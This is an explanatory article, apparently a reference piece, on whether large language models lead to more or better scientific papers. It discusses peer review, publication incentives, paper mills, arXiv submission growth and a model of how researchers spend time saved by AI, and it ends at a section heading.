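# Will Large Language Models Improve or Degrade Scientific Publishing? More Papers Versus Better Papers

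## How papers are published, and what "more" and "better" mean

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write, summarise, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. They reached a wide public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and scientists soon began using them on their papers. Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026) cites a survey of 5,000 academics by the journal *Nature*, in which 28 percent reported using AI to edit their articles, and around 8 percent to write a first draft, translate a paper or summarise other people's work.

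These uses save time. A researcher who finishes a manuscript in days instead of weeks can start the next one sooner, or can spend the saved time checking and strengthening the current one. Whether LLMs improve or degrade scientific publishing depends largely on how researchers use that time. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology in science* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes scientists as "highly polarized" over the technology. They disagree partly about facts that are hard to establish, because few researchers record how they use the time they save and there is no agreed measure of a paper's quality. The rest of the disagreement is about causes, particularly whether to blame the tools or the universities that reward long publication lists.

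### From idea to publication

Suppose a biologist suspects that a soil bacterium protects wheat from a fungus. She reads what others have found, designs an experiment, runs a first version and looks at the data. Her university and her grants pay for this. Her own judgement is the only filter at this point. If the data look poor, she drops the idea, and few people outside the laboratory hear of it. If they look promising, she completes the analysis, draws the figures and writes the manuscript with her co-authors, who are its first critics.

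She may then post it on a server such as arXiv, bioRxiv or SSRN as a preprint, a paper made public before other researchers have formally assessed it. These servers screen papers lightly and do not establish whether the findings are correct, so the number of preprints is roughly the number of papers authors chose to release.

Next she picks a journal. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, point out that authors screen their own work at this stage, because a rejection wastes their time and effort. In their model, an author submits to a selective journal only if her chance of acceptance is at least *c/v*, where *c* is the cost of submitting and *v* is how much more acceptance is worth to her than publishing somewhere less selective. If that extra value is five times the cost, she submits whenever she rates her chance at one in five or better. Part of *c* is the work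 of preparing the submission, so a tool that does this work should make her willing to submit with a lower chance of acceptance.

The manuscript now goes to the journal's editors. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, describe the steps at *Organization Science*, the management journal they help to edit. A managing editor checks for plagiarism and other basic problems. A deputy editor, who is a generalist, then decides whether the paper deserves reviewers' time, and a senior editor closer to the subject can still reject it. Rejecting a paper before any reviewer has read it is called desk rejection, and it removes papers that are plainly weak or don't suit the journal. The editors at *Organization Science* are volunteers, though some large journals employ professionals.

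Papers that survive go to peer review, in which other researchers in the field, usually unpaid, read the manuscript and advise the editor. The publisher BMC's *Editorial process after submission* asks reviewers to assess whether the methods, analysis and interpretation are technically sound and scientifically valid. Reviewers seldom repeat the experiment and instead work from the authors' account of it. Carl Bergstrom and Kevin Gross told UW News, the University of Washington's news service, in 2026 that peer review "is not, and never has been, a watertight seal of approval". It is also newer than many people assume. According to Gartenberg and colleagues, *Nature* did not require outside review of every submitted article until 1973, and *The Lancet* did not until 1976.

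The editor then accepts the paper, asks for minor or major revisions, or rejects it. Reviewing can therefore improve papers as well as screen them out. The biologist may have to repeat her experiment with a second strain of the fungus, for example, and the paper is stronger if the result holds. The publisher earns money from subscriptions or author fees, but usually doesn't pay the reviewers.

Rejection is seldom final, because researchers can submit the same manuscript to another journal, where new reviewers may assess it. The worst journals charge fees, accept almost everything and often claim a peer review that never happens. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors calls these predatory or pseudo-journals in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*. Peer review therefore sorts papers among journals more than it keeps bad ones out of print, and readers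 rely on that sorting. A newer model, "publish, review, curate", removes the single accept-or-reject decision. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Do we need revolution in peer review* (2026) contrasts it with the open review that *Nature* recently piloted, which makes reports public only for accepted papers.

### Where an LLM saves time

Duede and colleagues divide the work on a project into three kinds. *Discovery* is all the work done before the researcher learns what the project is worth, including framing hypotheses, running experiments and evaluating preliminary data. *Required work* is what any paper needs to be publishable, such as figures, typesetting, proofreading and submission paperwork. *Discretionary development* strengthens a study beyond the minimum a journal would accept. It includes follow-up experiments, deeper statistical analysis, and sensitivity analyses, which test whether the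 result holds under different assumptions.

An LLM can help with all of these. It can search the literature before the biologist starts, write code to test whether her result depends on one unusually wet field, and format her bibliography when she finishes. The distinction matters because speeding up chores reduces the work required for every paper, including those hardly worth writing, while speeding up the optional work of development makes it easier to be thorough. In Duede and colleagues' mathematical model of this division, researchers develop each paper less thoroughly when LLMs speed up discovery or chores, and more thoroughly when LLMs speed up development.

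It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a researcher used AI for chores or for development. In one sitting, a researcher may ask for code that draws a figure, which is a chore, and code that runs a robustness check, which is development. Detection software doesn't help much because it estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. Gartenberg and colleagues say the detector they used cannot detect help with coding or background research.

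Researchers also disagree about whether writing is part of doing science. Michael Eisen, then editor-in-chief of the journal *eLife*, said in *How generative AI could disrupt scientific publishing* (Conroy, 2023) that "it's never really the goal of anybody to write papers — it's to do science". On that view, writing is mostly a chore, and handing it to an LLM is pure gain. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West disagree. In their essay, one of four in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), they argue that researchers form, organise and refine their ideas by writing them down. If they are right, some of the time an LLM saves would have been spent thinking. Each view is probably right about some passages. Describing standard equipment takes little thought, but an author who cannot write the discussion section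 may not yet know what the results mean.

### "More" and "better"

"More papers" means higher output per researcher, regardless of the papers' quality. "Better papers" means papers that are sounder, more thoroughly developed or more important.

A paper can be sound, thorough or important without being all three. For example, a careful study of a trivial question is sound but unimportant. Duede and colleagues define thoroughness as the share *u*, between 0 and 1, of a project's maximum scientific value *v* that development captures. The researcher's payoff is the product *vu*, so a paper can improve because the author chose a more valuable project or because she developed an ordinary one further. Gartenberg and colleagues consider larger improvements: better methods for existing questions, such as analysing video and audio at a scale that used to be infeasible; new questions in the gaps between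 fields; and, most ambitiously, work that combines better methods with new questions.

A field can publish more papers without publishing worse ones. A researcher who goes from publishing two sound studies a year to four helps her field. The number of good papers can also rise while their share falls. Suppose a field goes from 100 papers a year, 30 of them worth reading, to 160, of which 40 are worth reading. The share of good papers drops from 30 percent to 25 percent, but there are ten more of them. Whether readers benefit depends on whether they can find those 40. Editors and reviewers are responsible for helping them do so, but selective journals do not automatically publish more papers when submissions rise. Bergstrom and Gross assume in their model that the elite journal has a fixed capacity, so extra submissions compete for the same places.

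Bender, Bergstrom and West object to counting papers as a measure of progress. In a reply to the other contributors in Binz, Alaniz and colleagues' *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023), the preprint of the same collection, they grant that one more car a day is progress for a factory. But they write that "we cannot equate papers and progress", because papers are messages that scientists send one another in a shared effort to understand the world. That seems right as a statement of what science is for, but it leaves open whether more messages help or hinder the effort.

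### Stand-ins for quality

Studies of LLMs and publishing have to measure quality somehow, and they use substitutes that are easier to observe.

*Acceptance* is useful because experts made the decision after looking at the paper, but it also reflects the journal's capacity, the topics its editors prefer and the competition that year. Gartenberg and colleagues note that published articles mix the authors' own work with the effects of editors' selection and the changes reviewers required. Studying manuscripts as they first arrive avoids this problem, but few people outside a journal have access to them.

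*Reviewers' scores* are finer-grained but noisy. Bergstrom and Gross model a review score as a manuscript's true quality, which no one observes directly, plus random error. In one of their illustrative cases, the error varies as much as quality does across manuscripts, so half of the variation in scores is noise and the correlation between score and quality is about 0.7. These numbers are assumptions, not estimates of how real reviewers perform, but they illustrate how loosely scores could track quality even if reviewers were unbiased.

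*Readability* is an appealing measure because it is easy to compute for thousands of texts. The usual formula, Flesch Reading Ease, gives higher scores to short sentences and words with few syllables. Jana Thiel, a management scholar at EDHEC Business School, objects in Thiel (2026), *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review of research*, that this captures an Anglo-American preference in prose and does not measure depth of argument. An author trained in the German philosophical tradition might score badly but reason very well. The evidence partly supports her, because the direction of the link between style and merit varies. At *Organization Science*, manuscripts with easier prose were desk-rejected less often. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), a study across many scientific fields, reports that LLM use reversed the relationship between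 complex writing and quality, which means that complex prose had previously been associated with higher quality.

*Citations* show that other researchers found a use for a paper, if only as something to argue against. They build up over years, so they are a poor guide to recent work, and they favour large fields and famous authors. *Error counts*, such as the number of references to works that don't exist, are more objective, but they cover only the errors someone thought to look for, and a paper with none of those errors can still be pointless.

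None of these stand-ins measures whether a finding is true. A readable, much-cited paper in a good journal, with accurate references, can still report an effect caused by chance or an unnoticed flaw. Other laboratories may discover this by repeating the work, but most studies are never repeated. Evidence about LLMs is therefore more convincing when several stand-ins with different weaknesses agree.

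### Three positions

One group of critics expects more machine-written text than the filters can handle. Emilio Quaia, who edits the radiology journal *Tomography*, told Undark that AI "will be an avalanche, unfortunately". Bender, Bergstrom and West describe how this might happen: researchers under pressure trade quality for speed, lazy authors send generated papers to many weak journals, and bad actors overwhelm a journal with fakes. An LLM makes a plausible manuscript much easier to produce, but checking it still takes an expert's time. Their essay is a forecast and needs measurements to support it.

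The optimists reply that the same tools can make research more rigorous. In the collection by Binz and colleagues, Eric Schulz and his co-authors compare an LLM to a knowledgeable research assistant who makes mistakes and needs checking. They say that drafts, code, questionnaires and summaries in their laboratories improved markedly after they adopted LLMs, though they admit that their experience may be biased. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writing in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), say that AI lets them do work that once took too much time, money and manual effort. Marco Marelli and colleagues, who take a middle position in the Binz collection, warn scientists not to underestimate how long it takes to vet an LLM's output, and that time has to be subtracted from the hours saved.

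A third position is that the problem comes mainly from incentives that predate LLMs. Thiel, otherwise an optimist, calls AI "just the accelerant" in a review system that has always had limited capacity. Gartenberg and colleagues, who see a surge of submissions at their own journal, attribute much of it to universities that count publications. Gross and Bergstrom, who also co-wrote the warning about mass-produced fake papers, told UW News that most academic scientists work in a system that rewards the number of publications above all else. Gross and Bergstrom argue that researchers would have less reason to submit so many papers if hiring and promotion depended on a candidate's best two or three.

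## Publication pressure before chatbots

Some people blame bad papers on incentives, an explanation that holds with or without AI. When employers reward long publication lists, some researchers cut corners. Others don't mean to, but get ahead because their habits happen to produce papers quickly. In this view, LLMs help meet a demand that employers created decades ago, and banning them wouldn't change that demand.

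### How careers came to depend on counts

American academics were already using the phrase "publish or perish" by the 1940s. Competition has since increased the pressure, because universities train many more PhDs than they have permanent posts for. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, cite figures showing that junior evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Larger teams may explain part of the rise, since every co-author can list the same paper.

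Committees count papers largely because counting is quick. A hiring panel would need weeks to read every applicant's work, and a tenure committee, which decides whether a professor on probation gets a permanent post, often lacks a specialist in the candidate's subject. Smaldino and McElreath quote the biologist Terry McGlynn on his experience serving on search committees: "I don't remember anybody looking at anybody's papers." He wrote that the number of publications mattered instead, along with the journals' impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize for theoretical work from the 1960s, said in 2013 that no university would hire him today because he would not seem productive enough.

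Some employers pay researchers directly for papers. Chinese universities widely offered cash bonuses for publications until the government acted to stop the practice in 2020. Other institutions credit an article only if its journal appears on an approved list, often the journals covered by a database such as Scopus or Web of Science. These lists are meant to exclude worthless journals, but they also make a listed journal valuable to anyone who wants to sell publication in it.

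Many publishers gained their own reason to favour volume when they began charging authors per article instead of charging libraries for access. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper quotes an estimate that astrophysicists pay about $2,400 per paper in journals that charge authors. Under this model, publishers earn money when they accept a paper and lose money when they reject one, although those that accept too much poor work risk losing their place on the approved lists.

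When careers depend on a count, people find ways to raise it. One such count is the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Smaldino and McElreath describe a group of researchers who posted six fake papers under an invented author's name. The papers heavily cited the group's own work, and the group's scores on Google Scholar rose dramatically.

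Evidence that the pressure harms ordinary research is harder to get. Smaldino and McElreath look at statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Raising it usually means collecting more data, which takes time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen urged his colleagues to raise power in 1962, and others repeated the advice for decades. Smaldino and McElreath assembled 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, meaning that studies would miss such an effect about three times out of four, and it showed no upward trend. Rewarding researchers for small, quick studies could explain the lack of improvement, but so could tight budgets or poor statistical training. Smaldino and McElreath call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and they built a model to check that their argument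 works in principle.

### A model in which no one cheats

The model follows 100 laboratories that compete to publish. Each laboratory has a level of effort *e*, from 1 to 100, which stands for the rigour of its methods. Rigour takes time, so in each time step a laboratory starts a new study with probability

*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.

A new hypothesis has a one in ten chance of being true. If it is true, the study finds a positive result with probability *W*, the laboratory's power. If it is false, the study still finds a positive result with probability

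α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

More effort therefore means fewer false positives. Journals in the model always publish a positive result on a new hypothesis and never publish a negative one. With *W* fixed at 0.8, the formulas give these values for a laboratory that tests only new hypotheses:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are false |
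|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 0.20 | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 68 | 88% |

Careless laboratories publish far more, mainly because more of their studies give publishable results. A laboratory at effort 15 starts only about 22 percent more studies than one at effort 75, but each study is twice as likely to give a publishable result because so many of its false hypotheses seem to be confirmed. It even publishes slightly more true findings, about 6 per 100 steps against 5. At the lowest effort, a laboratory publishes 8 true findings per 100 steps, along with 60 false ones that readers can't distinguish from them.

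After each time step, the model draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws another ten and copies the one that has accumulated the most credit for its publications. The copy inherits its parent's methods with occasional small random changes, much as a graduate student takes a supervisor's habits to a new job. Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory at effort 75, held power constant, and averaged the results of 50 runs of a million steps each. Effort collapsed and false discoveries became the norm. Copying the most productive laboratories was enough to cause this, even though no laboratory in the model lies or responds to incentives.

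Replication, in which one laboratory repeats another's study, did not keep effort from collapsing in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even under very favourable conditions. Every replication was publishable and earned half the credit of a new finding, while a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. The share of studies that were replications rose from 1 percent to only about 8 percent. Fixing the share at 50 percent slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it.

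To see why, they ran a simpler version without evolution, in which half the laboratories had effort 75 and half had effort 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores. A system that promotes only its top performers therefore keeps promoting careless laboratories even when careful ones do better on average.

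The result depends heavily on the rule that journals never publish negative results on new hypotheses. If journals published every completed study, the careless laboratory, at effort 15, would lead only by its 22 percent advantage in speed, and a tool that made careful work as fast as careless work would remove that lead. Under the original rule, even if the tool let both laboratories start studies equally often, the careless one would still publish about twice as many papers because it would get more positive results. On these formulas, saving researchers time protects rigour only if journals also stop favouring positive findings.

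The model also counts every paper equally. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many real committees try to judge quality and that volume is rarely the only thing that decides a career. They think adding prestigious journals to the model would change the details more than the outcome, because such journals favour surprising results, which are more likely to be false. The model is best read as a demonstration that honest people can produce a worsening literature. Measurement is needed to establish whether any real field is deteriorating, and how fast.

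### Paper mills

Fraud, by contrast, is deliberate. A paper mill is a business that produces fake or worthless papers and sells authorship of them to researchers who need publications. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast this trade is growing.

Specialists compile lists of suspected paper-mill products by looking for text and images that recur suspiciously across unrelated articles. Combined, these lists held 32,786 articles. The number of suspected articles published each year had been doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific articles had been doubling every 15 years. At those rates, suspected paper-mill output grows 16-fold in six years, while total output grows about 1.3-fold. Retractions, journals' formal withdrawals of published articles, had been doubling every 3.3 years, and articles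 that attracted comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report problems, every 3.6 years.

The steep curve may partly reflect better detection. Richardson and colleagues say that changes in scrutiny could create a false trend, and that fraud may always have been widespread. This objection applies less to their other evidence. They linked 2,213 articles that shared duplicated images and found that they fell into clusters, each concentrated in a few years and at a few publishers, as expected if mills produce papers in batches. Journals had retracted only about a third of these articles. At *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper, the researchers flagged 45 editors for anomalous patterns. These editors made up 0.25 percent of the journal's editors and handled 1.3 percent of its articles, but 30 percent of those it later retracted.

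Richardson and colleagues also followed ARDA, a company that guarantees publication in the journals it lists. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One of them, a journal about HIV/AIDS care, published an article on roasting hazelnuts. When Scopus dropped a group of these journals, ARDA removed them from its website and added new ones. The researchers suggest that ARDA's customers wanted indexed journals because their institutions gave credit only for those.

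Most of this happened before ChatGPT, when there was already demand for fake papers and an industry to meet it. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles in the duplicated-image network date from 2022 or later, and ARDA was offering more than 70 journals in 2021. Richardson concluded, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise*, that if science cannot deal with existing fraud, it is certainly not ready for what generative AI can add.

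### Two doublings at arXiv

If incentives explain nearly everything, the number of papers should have grown at roughly its old pace after LLMs arrived, because universities did not suddenly start rewarding publication much more. arXiv, the largest preprint server, offers a rough test. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its submissions for three Septembers:

| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since previous row |
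|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | about 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | about 40% |

Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, then doubled again in two. If the earlier rate had continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, about 15,700 fewer than it did. October's total rose to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

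The first period is not a clean baseline, because September 2024 came 22 months after ChatGPT's release. arXiv received about 244,000 papers in 2024, according to Open Data Pages, a site that compiles public statistics. That was over 34,000 more than in 2023, an increase of roughly 16 percent, so the pace was probably already picking up. The sharpest rise came later. According to arXiv's own *Monthly Submissions* page, it had received 1,999,183 papers by the end of 2021 and 2,980,812 by 12 March 2026. That is an average of about 19,500 a month between those dates, less than half the rate of the following September. A surge that late fits the arrival of more capable tools better than it fits the release of ChatGPT.

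The boom in AI research, as well as the use of LLMs, may explain some of the rise in arXiv submissions, since people who study AI routinely post there. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while submissions overall roughly doubled. Some of the AI papers exist because companies and governments invested heavily in the field, and would have been written without chatbots. But AI researchers are also likely to be among the heaviest users of AI tools, so the two explanations are hardest to separate where growth was fastest. arXiv's totals also depend on how many researchers in other fields choose to post there.

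Small counting errors can also create the appearance of a surge. In early 2026 Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics. His post *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) reported 780 for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, noticed that the search had dated each paper by its latest revision. Older papers that had since been revised dropped out of their original months, while the newest papers had had little time for revision, so recent months looked unusually full. A summary of the corrected data, posted by jjgreen, describes steady growth without a dramatic surge. The correction doesn't affect arXiv's own totals, but it suggests that, at least until early 2026, some fields had changed much less than others.

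People who handle the submissions mostly blame AI for the increase. Boboris, writing for arXiv, says advanced AI tools are "helping drive" it, and telescoper (2026) attributes most of it to AI. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, reports an influx of papers that sounded technical but had little content, and says its moderators now decline about half of submissions. These are judgements by people with heavy workloads, and none of them separates the causes statistically. But the reports come from both inside and outside the AI research boom, so the boom is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

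### What cheaper papers add to old incentives

Bad publishing incentives came before LLMs, but LLMs can still add to the problem, because the number of papers an incentive produces depends on how much work each paper takes. When a manuscript took weeks of skilled work, even very ambitious researchers could finish only a limited number. Boboris says that arXiv's moderators used to rely on this "practical limit" to spot people submitting far too often. Similarly, in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even the most careless laboratory can start only one study per time step. LLMs raise the limit on how many papers a researcher can finish, even if the rewards for publishing stay the same.

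Woit writes that senior scientists have long been able to put their names on lots of mediocre papers because they had many students and postdocs to write them. Once AI agents can write such papers faster than those students and postdocs, he argues, anyone can do the same. At one management journal, AI writing rose most among authors at schools with strong publication incentives, which suggests that these incentives encourage researchers to use AI.

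The best reply to this pessimism comes from Avasthi (2026), a cell biologist who discloses that Claude organised her complaints into a first draft. She argues that a scientist with AI tools and automated equipment can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that the work is still science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. In her view, treating fast output as a symptom of bad incentives confuses speed with carelessness, and the amount of science published should not depend on how many hours volunteer moderators can spare.

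She is right that we can't tell from a submission count whether researchers are discovering more or just publishing more thin papers. Some of the extra papers at arXiv are surely good. But arXiv also complains of papers with very little content and of "salami papers", which split one study into several papers. Splitting a study makes sense mainly when someone is counting papers, and a researcher who simply worked faster would have no reason to do it.

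Changing what universities reward would reduce the temptation whichever tools researchers use, but it would be slow, while researchers can adopt a new AI tool in an afternoon. Smaldino and McElreath point out that institutions have to change together, because those that change first often suffer for it. A department that stops counting papers may find that its graduates lose jobs to candidates with longer publication lists.

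## What researchers do with the time that language models save

Even researchers who don't care about publishing many papers may write thinner ones once LLMs speed up their work. Duede and colleagues reached this conclusion in July 2026 with a mathematical model of how scientists divide their time. The model assumes that researchers want to produce as much scientific value as they can over the long run, and that LLMs save time, cost almost nothing and add no errors, as enthusiasts describe them. These generous assumptions separate the effects of speed from the effects of faulty tools, so any harm the model predicts would remain even if the tools stopped making mistakes.

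### When to stop and when to give up

A researcher in the model works through a long series of projects, and her only scarce resource is time. Each project begins with a discovery phase of fixed length *s*, after which she learns *v*, the most scientific value the project could yield. She can drop the project, which earns her nothing, or develop it into a paper.

Developing a paper takes time *t* = *a* + *b*, where *a* is the time for required work and *b* the time for discretionary development. The paper's thoroughness, *u*(*t*), is zero until *t* reaches *a*, because an unfinished manuscript is worth nothing to anyone else. It then rises towards 1 with diminishing returns, so the first follow-up experiment adds more than the fifth. The paper is worth *v*·*u*(*t*).

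Over many projects, she produces value at an average rate

λ = (average value per project) / (*s* + average development time per project),

where dropped projects count as zero in both averages. This long-run rate of return is also the opportunity cost of her time. If she normally produces 0.2 units of value a month, a month of extra work on the current paper has to add at least 0.2 units, or she would do better to start something new.

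Her best policy follows from that comparison. She develops a paper until

*v*·*u*′(*t*) = λ,

where *u*′(*t*) is the rate at which thoroughness is still growing. At that point, another day on the paper adds exactly as much as a day spent elsewhere. Valuable projects get more development, because the same gain in thoroughness is worth more when *v* is large.

In the model, a researcher drops any project whose value is below a threshold, *v*₀. At that threshold, the best possible paper is worth only as much as the time it takes to develop, so *v*₀·*u*(*t*) = λ*t*. She ignores the months she has already spent on discovery because she can't get them back.

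Duede and colleagues took the mathematics from behavioural ecology. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, published in 1976, describes how long an animal should feed in one place before moving on. A bird on a berry bush picks the easy berries first, so its rate of feeding falls the longer it stays. It should leave when that rate drops to the average for the whole area, counting the time it spends flying between bushes. If the bushes are closer together, the average is higher, and the bird should leave each bush sooner, with more berries still on it. By the same reasoning, if an LLM shortens the time it takes to start the next project, a researcher should leave each project sooner, with more of it left undone.

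### Three ways to save time

Duede and colleagues speed up one stage of the work at a time. Each speedup raises λ, because a researcher would produce more per month even if she kept all her old habits. The effect on her papers depends on what else changes.

**Faster discovery** makes researchers choosier and each paper less thorough. Writing up a mediocre result is less attractive when a better project may be only weeks away, so *v*₀ rises and a researcher drops more projects. She also stops sooner on the projects she keeps, because an hour of development achieves no more than before but her time is now worth more. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) predicts similar behaviour in vibe researching, where AI agents do much of the work. It argues that agents can cut literature surveys and data processing from weeks to days, which would let researchers pursue more ideas and abandon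 dead ends earlier. It cites no direct measurement of this in research, only speed gains in programming and customer support.

**Faster required work** makes researchers less choosy and, again, makes each paper less thorough. When chores take less time, a researcher's time becomes more valuable, which is a reason to drop weak projects, but those projects also take less work to publish. Duede and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger for a borderline paper. Suppose an LLM removes one day of chores from every paper. The borderline paper then takes one day less, and the higher value of her time offsets only a fraction of that day. This fraction is the paper's development time divided by the average time between her published papers. It is always less than one because the time between papers also includes discovery and the projects she dropped. She therefore writes up some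 results that she would once have left unpublished. However, development beyond the required work is as slow as ever and her time is more valuable, so she stops earlier.

**Faster discretionary work** makes each paper more thorough. If an LLM doubles the speed of follow-up analyses, each hour a researcher spends on them achieves twice as much. An hour spent on other papers also becomes more valuable, but its value can't double, because part of that hour would go to discovery and chores that are no faster than before. She therefore develops each paper further. Tools that speed up checking have the same effect if researchers use them for checks they could have skipped. The effect on *v*₀ is less certain. *v*₀ falls if each extra percent of development brings a smaller percentage gain as the paper matures, but without a condition like this it could rise or fall.

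Duede and colleagues expect these effects to differ by field. In some technical fields, LLMs help people find promising projects quickly, so researchers will probably become more selective. In disciplines based on fieldwork, LLMs may mostly speed up analysis and writing after the data are collected, so a larger share of studies may be published.

### A worked example

Duede and colleagues give no numerical example, so the one here is this reference's own. Suppose every project has value *v* = 1 and thoroughness 1 − e^(−*b*), where *b* is months of discretionary work. One month then yields 63 percent of the project's value, two months 86.5 percent, and three months 95 percent. Suppose also that discovery and required work together take *s* + *a* = 4.39 months.

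The researcher's output of value per month is

(1 − e^(−*b*)) / (4.39 + *b*).

Her long-run rate is highest when e^*b* − 1 − *b* = 4.39, which gives *b* = 2. This satisfies the stopping rule, because after two months thoroughness is growing at e^(−2) = 0.135 a month, which equals her long-run rate of 0.865 / 6.39 = 0.135 a month.

Now suppose that an LLM halves *s* + *a* to about 2.2 months, or that it leaves *s* + *a* alone and doubles the speed of discretionary work. Solving the same problem again gives:

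| | Discretionary months | Thoroughness | Months per paper | Papers per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the LLM | 2.00 | 86.5% | 6.39 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| *s* + *a* halved | 1.56 | 79% | 3.75 | 3.20 | 2.52 |
| Discretionary work twice as fast | 1.25 | 92% | 5.64 | 2.13 | 1.95 |

Halving *s* + *a* raises the number of papers by about 70 percent and their total value by about 55 percent, but lowers thoroughness by seven or eight percentage points. Doubling the speed of discretionary work yields about 13 percent more papers and 20 percent more total value, and each paper is better. Even then, the researcher spends three weeks less on each paper, which is more thorough because the work goes twice as fast.

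Many scientists hope instead to write the same number of papers and spend all the saved time improving them. After *s* + *a* is halved, the researcher could do this by spending 4.2 months on the discretionary part of each paper. Thoroughness would reach 98.5 percent, but her total value would rise by only 14 percent instead of 55, because the last few months on each paper would add very little.

She would lose much less by compromising. If she kept to her old two months of discretionary work, her papers would be as thorough as before, she would publish 2.86 a year, and her total value would be just 2 percent below the best she could do. In this example, the model gives her only a weak reason to cut corners. Professional pride or a journal's refusal to accept less thorough papers could outweigh it.

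### Choosier researchers can write better papers

With only one project value, the example can't show researchers becoming more or less selective. Suppose instead that values range evenly from 0 to 1, discovery takes two months, required work takes one, and the thoroughness formula stays the same. The results are then:

| | Threshold *v*₀ | Thoroughness at *v* = 0.5 | Papers per year | Average value per paper | Value per year |
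|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the LLM | 0.30 | 81% | 2.1 | 0.56 | 1.16 |
| Discovery twice as fast | 0.42 | 74% | 2.8 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Required work twice as fast | 0.25 | 79% | 2.5 | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| Discretionary work twice as fast | 0.26 | 88% | 2.5 | 0.57 | 1.41 |

When discovery speeds up, the researcher drops 42 percent of her projects instead of 30 percent. She develops each remaining project less thoroughly, but her average paper is worth slightly more because she no longer publishes her weakest ideas. When chores speed up instead, she publishes projects she would previously have dropped, and the average value per paper falls. The gain from faster discovery depends on projects varying a lot in value. It disappears in the single-value example, where there are no weak ideas to drop.

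### Does "more, less well" follow?

Duede and colleagues conclude that LLMs will impel researchers "to do more, less well—rather than the same amount, better." In their third result, however, faster discretionary work leads to more thorough papers. They acknowledge that LLMs will probably speed up several stages at once, but they analyse each stage separately.

If an LLM made discovery, chores and discretionary development all twice as fast, the researcher would in effect have two years' work time in every year, so she would publish twice as many papers, each as thorough as before. In the model, papers get thinner only if LLMs speed up the other work more than they speed up discretionary development. Whether the slogan holds therefore depends on which tasks LLMs speed up most, and that could change as the tools improve.

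"Less well" also describes individual papers, not science as a whole. λ rises in all three cases, so by the model's measure the researcher always produces more total value. Science may gain less, because the model leaves out some losses, including other people's time. Reviewers have to assess the extra papers, and readers have to find the ones they need. Suppose each paper takes time that other people could have used to produce a fixed amount of value in their own research. In the single-value example with *s* + *a* halved, this loss would have to reach 0.68 per paper, about two-thirds of the value of a perfect paper, to cancel the gain. That seems too high for a typical paper.

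This calculation places a high value on other people's time but assumes they have enough of it. If they don't, the conclusion changes. Someone who can read only 50 papers a year, however many appear, gets about 9 percent less from 50 papers at 79 percent thoroughness than from 50 at 86.5 percent. Thinner papers are a loss for that reader unless she has a good way to choose among the larger number. The case for "less well" is strongest where attention is the limit.

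The model also assumes that institutions don't change. Duede and colleagues think this is reasonable in the short run, since individual scientists change their habits faster than universities and journals change their policies. They expect institutions to respond eventually, but warn that the same response won't suit every discipline.

The model's researcher is rewarded only for scientific value, whereas many real employers also count papers. Adding a flat credit for each publication to the single-value example, worth half as much as a perfect paper, lowers thoroughness from 86.5 to 78 percent even without LLMs. Halving *s* + *a* without the credit lowers it to 79 percent, and making both changes lowers it to 65 percent. On these invented numbers, critics of LLMs and critics of incentives are each describing about half of the problem. Removing the flat credit would make papers more thorough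 with or without LLMs, but faster work would still reduce thoroughness.

### Which work gets faster

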